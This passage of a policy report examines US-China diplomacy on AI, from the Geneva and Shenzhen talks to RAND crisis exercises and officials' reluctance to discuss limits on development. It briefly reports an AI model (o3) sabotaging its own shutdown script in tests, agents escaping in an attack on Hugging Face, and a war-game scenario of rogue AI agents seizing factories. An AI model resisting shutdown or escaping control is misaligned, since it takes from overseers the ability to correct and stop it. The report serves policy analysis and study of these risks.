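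Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI built for particular jobs, such as finding drugs or driving cars. Each country would permit any tool that met its safety standards. AGI developers would have to show, with numbers, that their system was safe enough, much as regulators expect a nuclear reactor to have less than a 0.0001% chance of a meltdown in a year. Nobody can yet do this, so the standard would in effect halt AGI development, and each government would adopt it for its own protection. The United States and China could later press other countries to follow.

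This plan needs less trust than a treaty, because a country that fears losing control of AGI has no reason to build it even if its rival cheats. But a government that doesn't share this fear has no reason to adopt the standard, and would gain from ignoring it if Tegmark turned out to be wrong. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because the general models that companies already sell as tools for writing software can also act on their own for hours.

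### Is dominance the same as security?

If the United States gained the lead it wanted and kept control of its AI, it would become more powerful, but neither Americans nor the rest of the world would necessarily be safer. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether a single dominant power keeps the peace or provokes other countries to unite against it. Superior technology also does not guarantee that a country gets its way. The United States had an overwhelming advantage over the Taliban but still left Afghanistan in 2021 because it was not willing to do what winning required.

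Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves. These points justify keeping up with China, but Amodei asks for the largest possible lead. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when a war also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI became so powerful that none of those mattered, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

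Dominance could also make shared dangers harder to manage. The Cairo Review argues that no safety rules will be accepted worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies help write them, and that trying to contain China has made such cooperation less likely. Amodei's coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards. That might produce good rules for most of the world but leave out China, where they are needed more than anywhere except the United States.

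Anthropic's paper compares a large American lead with near parity and makes the lead look much better. It leaves out a future in which both governments limit what they build. Near parity with no limits is frightening, so the comparison is useful, but it can't show that a large lead is better than an agreement.

### A smaller prize and a smaller threat

If Fearon is right, the United States and China could each tolerate the other having AGI, because both would keep their nuclear deterrents. Winning the race would then matter less, so a government would need less confidence that its rival will do the same before it holds back itself.

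But for the same reason, each government would also have less need of a treaty. A country that can survive coming second, which is also the hope behind RAND's "Rideout" strategy, has less reason to open its data centres to foreign inspectors to keep a rival from coming first. Fearon thinks the fear of wonder weapons justifies neither intensive arms racing nor pre-emptive attacks. He considers the threat exaggerated and doubts that a costly response is worthwhile, and a strict halt to AI development would be very costly.

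Both sides of the debate therefore have to be consistent about how much the winner would gain. Someone who wants to race for dominance can't dismiss the rival's alarm, and if the reason for a halt is to prevent one country from dominating the world, its supporters can't call a government irrational for wanting to be that country. Fearon's argument removes much of the support for both positions.

The preference for getting there first does less to weaken the case for restraint based on the danger of losing control of AI, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. It also leaves the case based on terrorism, which he considers a greater threat to national security than a rival's AGI. AI that helped individuals make biological weapons would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country was ahead. Fearon sees a possible common interest in preventing this, as there once was in keeping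 nuclear weapons from spreading. He expects even this cooperation to be extremely difficult, because the same knowledge helps terrorists make pathogens and companies make vaccines.

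## What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious accidents, and to have people, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to an American official, they have also agreed to keep people involved in other military decisions. None of these agreements limits AI development. They are easy to overrate because the record consists mostly of separate accounts that each government gave after a meeting, and one of the boldest parts comes from a television interview.

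| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Where the evidence comes from | Place between hotline and halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond a first exchange of views | Separate official accounts | Talks only |
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate official accounts | Narrow use limit |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing | Talks only |
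| Washington, September 2026 | A date for the next exchange, and an incident channel | White House fact sheet; Beijing confirmed the channel | Hotline |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Closer cooperation on AI | Chinese account | Talks only |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions | Bessent's interview with CNBC | Use limit, if it holds |

### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi arranged the first official talks on AI between their governments, and their officials met in Geneva for a day the following May. Two technology policy officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who has since joined Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese delegation included people from technology agencies, but its leader, Yang Tao, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North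 America and Oceania.

The Americans raised the risks of advanced AI and what they saw as China's misuse of it, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office. A diplomat who manages the whole US-China relationship will tend to treat AI as one more dispute within it. That diplomat may be the right person to arrange a hotline but is poorly placed to settle how inspectors should count chips or test a model.

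Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, along with a vaguer line about developing military AI prudently. The United States had publicly made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up little by agreeing, but China's commitment was new.

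The Lima promise is a narrow use limit that covers only the final decision to launch. An AI system could still watch for incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a launch, and a president with a few minutes to respond might have little basis for overruling it. Neither side can check whether the other complies.

### A dialogue and an incident channel

Official talks on AI resumed slowly under Trump. He visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and four days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that China and the United States would start a government dialogue on AI (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). That put them roughly where they had been in Geneva two years before. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, while DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and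 Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

The next summit produced a more definite agreement. The weekend before Xi arrived in Washington in September, Bessent met Chinese officials, and the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", set the next exchange for November at the latest, and announced a channel for "SI incidents".

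Beijing confirmed the AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. These confidence-building measures are among the milder forms of agreement.

The dialogue's name makes it sound more ambitious than it is, because Washington now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but two months later Chinese state media still reported Xi talking about "artificial intelligence".

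A larger gap is that nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an incident must threaten the other country's security, Washington could have kept quiet about the attack on Hugging Face, although reporting it would have taught Beijing a good deal about how agents escape. If every serious loss of control counts, each government would have to report its own companies' failures to its main rival. The American proposal before the summit suggests a narrow definition.

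It is also unclear how far the two sides have got in setting up the channel. In his speech on November 10, Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to establish, The Straits Times reported. He also expected the two countries to exchange testing practices, which would take them a step past the hotline, to the loose form of shared safety tests.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Chinese account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, includes a pledge to cooperate more on AI and an intention to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global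 Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum of safeguards would be good, but that they had not discussed what the minimum should be, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Without a definition, the minimum could be as light as a shared list of test questions or as strict as a cap on training, though nothing Trump said in public points to a cap.

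Bessent made a more specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He listed this among the major achievements of the trip, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included it.

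The missing text matters because Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then spent an hour choosing and striking targets unsupervised, that would break the first version but comply with the second. The Lima promise was also about control, whereas both of these versions require only that a person be "involved", which would include an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds.

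Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. He supports the understanding, but thinks the two governments have to define which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to depend on the machine's advice. He also thinks there are too few detailed scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

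There is some reason to believe Beijing did agree to something like this. In March 2026 a spokesman for its Defence Ministry said that people must keep control of all weapon systems that use AI, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted American companies to let it use their AI without restrictions, so he had an obvious reason to stress human control. Still, both governments find this position easy to state in public, so their leaders are likely to share it in private.

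If the understanding holds, it will be a broader limit on the use of AI than the one from Lima. It doesn't restrict the training runs in Memphis or Horinger, and Bessent was open about that. In the same interview, he said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

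### What each government has said about slowing down

Both governments were forced to respond publicly when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower AI progress in September 2026. Trump's answers differed more in tone than in substance. On September 21 he wrote that the government "will rein things in if we have to", according to The Independent News' *Trump-Xi talks go beyond trade* (2026). The next day he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports.

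In Shenzhen, Trump said AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed watching, and he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, VOA reported. So he accepts safeguards in principle but rejects the kind of international control that a cap or a halt would need. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, similarly wrote that the new dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

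Beijing's first response to the appeals was hostile. When Reuters asked about them on September 14, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). Reuters had mentioned Amodei's warning about a Chinese advantage in its question, so Guo may have been rejecting the hostility towards China rather than the idea of slowing down.

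Bloomberg asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to clarify, and a day later the ministry gave a softer reply, published in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). Guo said AI was developing at "incredible speed", which made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of recommendations that Chinese authorities had released the day before.

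Guo acknowledged the pace and the danger, and called for safeguards. He did not accept a slower pace or explicitly rule one out. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump rejected a similar arrangement at the UN a week later. The two governments are willing to discuss AI with each other, but they disagree about whether those talks should lead to rules for everyone.

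### Declarations by other governments

The United States and China have sometimes signed the same general declaration. In November 2023, at a summit hosted by Britain, both joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks together. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Both texts rank below the hotline on the scale because neither required governments to share specific information with each other.

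China has since promoted an organisation of its own. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). The United States did not sign. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that Xi used the conference to argue that AI governance should be a global effort and to object to what he considers excessive national security concerns.

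Lin Jian, the ministry spokesman, presented the organisation mainly as a way to give poorer countries a greater voice and help them catch up in AI. In September Xi also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These plans would spread AI rather than restrain it, and a cap on training would become harder to enforce as more countries gained the skills to build advanced models. But they might help with a later agreement by giving Beijing a forum where it could ask many governments to sign.

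The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, 2026, is closer to an agreement on safety. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

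The Paris Call combines a hotline with the loose form of shared testing. Neither the United States nor China has joined, so it can't be a restraint agreement between the main rivals. But companies usually learn of an accident before governments do. If OpenAI keeps its promise, other signatories might hear about another attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if the US government decides it doesn't count as an incident for the Chinese channel.

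### Rules for autonomous weapons

Talks on weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision have gone on much longer. After 13 years, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the conference did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

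This agreement, still being prepared, would limit how AI is used, so even a binding treaty would not restrict the training of general models. It would resemble the Shenzhen understanding, but with a written text and many more parties.

The Pentagon isn't waiting for the text before setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. It aims for the command to begin work by October 1, 2027, according to an internal memo described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That is more than a year before the experts' deadline. By then the United States will probably have bought weapons and trained people around its own rules, so negotiators may find it easier to describe existing practice than to change it.

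### The UN, Manchester and Miami

Two days after the Geneva decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The proposal, reported in Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), is a request to governments and has no signatories so far. Its place on the scale depends on the overseers' powers. The framework would do little more than a hotline if they only collected accident reports, but it could support a cap if they could inspect training runs.

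The timetable is ambitious, given that governments took 13 years to decide to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject. Guterres's plan suits China, which prefers to work mainly through the UN, but Trump and Kratsios have both already rejected global control of AI.

Britain is trying a smaller forum. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. He wants to pursue it through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement there would fill the biggest gap in the Paris Call. But the group works by consensus, so any of the three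 could block it.

As proposed, the compact ranks with shared safety tests, and its strictness would depend on the independent checks. In arguing for it, Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. A rule against letting it do so would go further and limit development, because developers would have to keep people in charge of AI research even when that slowed them down. Burnham has so far offered principles rather than such a rule. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he has also indicated these principles should come before a British law on AI. Slow international talks could therefore delay limits in Britain.

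The United States chairs the G20 until the end of 2026 and has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reports. The G20 summit is in Miami on December 14 and 15, and Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the main subjects as simpler economic regulation, energy security and new technologies. AI could come up under new technologies, but the two presidents also have tariff cuts to complete. They could make useful progress just by writing down what they agreed in Shenzhen, including whether it applies to every military decision that involves AI or only to launching major operations.

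## Why do national security officials rarely discuss limits on development?

There seems to be no systematic count of how often national security officials mention limits on AI development. The claim that they rarely do comes from reading their speeches, essays and strategy documents, so it could be wrong about what they say elsewhere. Officials in both countries now speak about the dangers of AI quite often, and some sound as worried as the scientists, but they very rarely suggest that both countries should build less or build more slowly.

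### What officials have said

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) comes closest to a survey. It collects public statements by policymakers and technical experts in both countries. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, using search terms such as the Chinese words for "existential risk" and "alignment", and they describe their approach as neither systematic nor comprehensive. The collection therefore shows that such statements exist, but not how common they are.

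American politicians in the collection are fairly blunt about the risks of AI. Four senators, including Mitt Romney, warned that advanced AI could one day help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Representative Don Beyer thought Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. In China, a national standards committee told companies to be cautious with any model that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself.

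But on international cooperation, the proposals in the American statements are mostly for common standards with friendly countries, and those in the Chinese statements are for risk-based testing, a UN institution and equal access to the technology. The demands closest to a limit on development come from scientists. In 2023 a group that included leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" for AI systems. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, and developers would have to convince regulators during training that their systems would not cross any.

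Serving officials have followed the same pattern. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. Washington has since become more worried. An executive order of June 2026 invites but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before release, so that security agencies can secretly test its hacking abilities, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In the autumn Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and its remit reportedly includes how Washington should handle AI incidents, according to Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort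 defense*.

The head of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Such a system could eventually include limits on training, but the published phrase doesn't mention any.

Former officials can speak more freely. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) warns of terrorists with new bioweapons, military AI that starts a war by accident, a market crash caused by automated trading, and a misaligned system that gravely harms humanity. He calls it deeply irresponsible for the two countries to race ahead without talking about these dangers. Yet he asks only for regular talks between senior officials while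 each country keeps competing for the lead, and he proposes no limit on what either may build.

Sullivan explains why he thinks AI needs something other than traditional arms control. Some of his reasons are familiar: algorithms are harder to count than missiles, the same model can have both scientific and military uses, and private companies develop the technology. He adds that arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened each other, while AI also brings danger from terrorists and misaligned systems. Experts also disagree about whether AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, or produce superintelligence within a few years. Sullivan sees these as reasons to start early on something as ambitious as nuclear arms control, though other people use almost the same reasons to explain why limits are hopeless.

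People in Washington can openly discuss stopping a rival's AI, but security officials rarely suggest that each side limit its own AI in return for the other doing the same. An August 2026 report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) advises the United States to prepare to compete with China over AGI and to cooperate where possible. If China were about to get AGI first, the options of its lead author, former White House official Jacob Stokes, would include sabotage, cyberattack and, as the last and most dangerous, missiles and bombs, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

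Some elected politicians want limits. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But she was asking for an American law and didn't say how to get China to accept similar limits.

### The case against signing

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by Chris McGuire, gives the most complete explanation by a former official. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term and led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under Biden.

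In his view, Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. It is about eight months behind and thinks it can catch up, so it will refuse any limit that would prevent this. If it did sign, nobody could verify compliance, and it would probably cheat. McGuire calls the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons sensible but expects no similar promise about other weapons, because neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI there. (The later understanding about people's involvement in military decisions, if it holds, asks for much less than that.)

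McGuire is open to limits later. He first wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then, he argues, fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would expect better American AI to catch any cheating. On this account, officials avoid discussing limits because it is too early for them.

It is hard to see when the time would be right for an agreement. McGuire's argument better explains why China might come to want one than why the United States would still offer it. With a two-year lead, the United States would have even less reason to limit itself than it has now. China, frightened by that lead, might look for other ways to stop American AI.

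Dodge and Hochberg, who are researchers rather than officials, oppose an agreement at any time. They expect American courts and agencies to enforce a treaty against American companies while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies ignore it. They also think inspectors would find nothing useful to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign. They point out that Chinese organisations already get round chip controls by renting access to chips. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and develop AI as fast as it can.

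Dodge and Hochberg object to limits mainly because they don't trust China, even though AI alarms them. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Better evidence that AI is dangerous may therefore not persuade people like them to support limits.

The two arguments contradict each other about what China wants. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China is keen on AI arms control because it plans to cheat and because a slowdown elsewhere would help it catch up. McGuire believes that Chinese leaders distrust arms control and will refuse any serious limit. Both could be partly right if China likes broad international rules but dislikes limits that require inspections. The simplest test would be to propose a specific limit with inspections and see how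 China responds, but neither Dodge and Hochberg nor McGuire recommends this.

Their shared claim that nobody could check compliance is fair for a ban on research, but too broad as a general rule. Inspectors could roughly check whether training stays under a high cap if both governments let them in.

Sceptics also argue that the leading country has the most to lose by stopping. The R Street Institute warns that if the United States limits its own companies, other countries can catch up or overtake it. A cap on the size of training runs would idle far more American computing power than Chinese. But some sceptics write as if any American slowdown would give China the lead. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, calls this a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

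All of these are reasons not to sign an agreement, but they don't explain why officials avoid even discussing one. Washington and Moscow spent years talking about a nuclear test ban before they knew how to check it. One explanation comes from the R Street Institute, which supports talks with China about accidents and crises but fears that a productive dialogue can "drift" into binding limits. It therefore wants negotiators to stay well away from such limits. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also used the word "drift" when he warned about the new dialogue. Officials who think this way have a reason to keep limits off the agenda even if nobody intends to agree to any.

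### What Beijing suspects

Chinese officials tend to see a proposal to slow down as a request that China stay behind. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was common practice and that the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry, the Los Angeles Times reports. Amodei's appeal for slower progress and tighter chip controls came a few days later.

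Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks altogether, which is probably the answer Beijing would like least.

Chinese military thinking may add to the suspicion. According to McGuire, leading Chinese strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions to the United States for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. These are an American's inferences about people he negotiated against, although his account of the strategists' views draws on their own writings.

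The CNAS report gave Beijing more reason for suspicion. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treats it as proof that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from disputes about rules to fantasies of force. The newspaper is state-run and often publishes outraged coverage, and the article says little about the report's interest in cooperation. Still, a Chinese official who reads that a former White House official has considered bombing data centres has good reason to hesitate before telling Washington where China's are.

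China's ties to its partners can also make agreement harder. Sullivan says the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, though it was a single sentence that hardly anyone would dispute. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to break visibly with Moscow to agree with Washington. An official who remembers that negotiation may reasonably doubt that a cap on computing power is worth raising.

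Each government therefore suspects that restraint would favour the other, but they seem to have different agreements in mind. American sceptics imagine a treaty that the United States would obey and China would not, while Chinese officials imagine a slowdown during which the chip controls stay in place. An agreement with inspections and easier access to chips would address much of both concerns, though members of Congress would probably raise new objections.

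Chinese officials' views are harder to judge. They can't easily publish personal views as Sullivan and McGuire did, so the record consists mostly of ministry statements and state media, which wouldn't show any disagreement inside the government.

### Nobody's job

If both presidents wanted to discuss a cap on training, it isn't clear whom they would send. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test an advanced model have little power.

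The US government's most experienced AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI can examine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others only with the companies' consent, and it can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

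The NSA has far more influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward partner for Chinese negotiators. The State Department has an arms control bureau, but Treasury Secretary Bessent's department handles the talks with China because they grew out of trade negotiations and he has the president's confidence. He has a small staff for the talks. The R Street Institute says the Treasury should not be setting technical standards for AI safety.

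China has a similar problem, with responsibility for AI split among many agencies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates what chatbots may say, the industry ministry handles technical standards, the planning commission deals with data centres, and the security ministries and the army have interests of their own. The Foreign Ministry, which usually talks to the Americans, can't give orders to any of them. China's counterpart to CAISI is a network of universities and laboratories that does no testing itself. Asia Society thinks the officials who matter most may never meet an American negotiator. One of them is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits above the internet regulator.

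Most of the agencies that have authority also have the job of keeping an American advantage. The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and the Commerce Department runs the export controls. Sullivan writes that in office he worked hard to keep the American lead. An official whose job is to stay ahead can suggest a hotline without questioning that job, but would find it much harder to suggest that being ahead matters less than both sides stopping.

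The institutional explanation comes mostly from outsiders. Officials rarely say in public that their own department isn't up to the task. Asia Society regards mistrust and rivalry as more fundamental, and uses bureaucracy only to explain why political will produces little when it does appear. That seems right. A lack of offices for this work can explain why a negotiation would go badly, but it doesn't stop a government from making a proposal. The United States, for instance, proposed the Baruch Plan before it had any arms control bureaucracy.

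Private ownership also makes limits harder to propose, but it doesn't explain why officials fail to discuss them. The small teams that understand the best models work for companies, so an official who wants to propose a limit has to rely on people whose business it would restrict. Yet the American government can restrict these companies when it wants to. Dodge and Hochberg describe how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release.

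### How officials reason in a rehearsed crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give a less polished picture than officials' speeches, which are written for an audience. By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of them with nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven. Each takes two hours and needs no preparation. In the usual version, ten to sixteen people play the heads of American security departments, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players receive news of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, debate what the president should do, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse. Note-takers record what the players argued about and what they wished they had.

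*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario about loss of control. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

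Before participants knew who was responsible, they saw a difficult choice. If it was China, they wanted to move forces quickly to deter it around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. After they learned who was responsible, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital and wished a private channel for such emergencies already existed.

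Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the participants wanted. These include ways to shut down infected machines, secure communications, backups for food and finance, and weapons against the rogue AI, including electromagnetic pulses. Neither list includes a limit on developing more powerful AI. In every group, at least some people wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. Two groups also discussed what could be done in advance, including building shutdown switches into networked products.

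This is the best available evidence that people with security experience don't propose limits, even when the scenario includes the disaster that limits are meant to prevent. An important weakness is that the exercise asks participants how to respond to a crisis, and once rogue agents are loose in the world's factories, a cap on future training is of little immediate use. RAND designed the series on the assumption that American policy on AGI would develop more through crises than through rules made in advance.

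Another scenario comes closer to the choice between racing and restraint. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. Participants learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Many participants suggested investment, looser energy rules, or giving companies access to secret government data.

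The participants' advice depended heavily on their beliefs. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding, or "entente", with China. (Amodei uses "entente" for an alliance of democracies against China.) So some participants do consider restraint when a scenario makes them choose.

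Officials seem to favour a limit only if they believe both that extremely powerful AI is coming soon and that building it is more dangerous than losing the race to build it. Those who doubt that it is coming see nothing to limit, while those who expect it but mainly fear a Chinese victory want to go faster. Convincing officials that AGI is near could therefore lead them to race harder without making them more interested in restraint.

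Officials more readily say they are uncertain about AGI than that they think it is far away. In 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, noted that AGI had no agreed definition and asked congressional committees to estimate how likely it was. Sullivan describes the disagreement among experts without taking a side. Outsiders have only inferred that most officials privately think AGI is far away. The inference is plausible for Beijing, where policymakers have talked more about applying AI than about reaching AGI.

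Restrictions came up more directly in a scenario about biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic while governments and terrorists try to get similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or target the specific groups that might misuse them. Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. RAND Europe has since used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in groups of fifteen to twenty (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). No comparable exercise with Chinese officials has become public, so this evidence covers only one side of the rivalry.

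### Judgement, habit or secrecy?

If officials rarely discuss limits because they have considered and rejected them, they should be able to say what would change their minds, and some of them should be working on the obstacles. McGuire says exactly what would make an agreement possible. There is less sign that officials are working on the obstacles. Almost everyone who opposes a limit mentions verification, yet in 2026 much of the work on how to verify one was still at the proposal stage. A government that considered verification the only obstacle would presumably be spending more on it.

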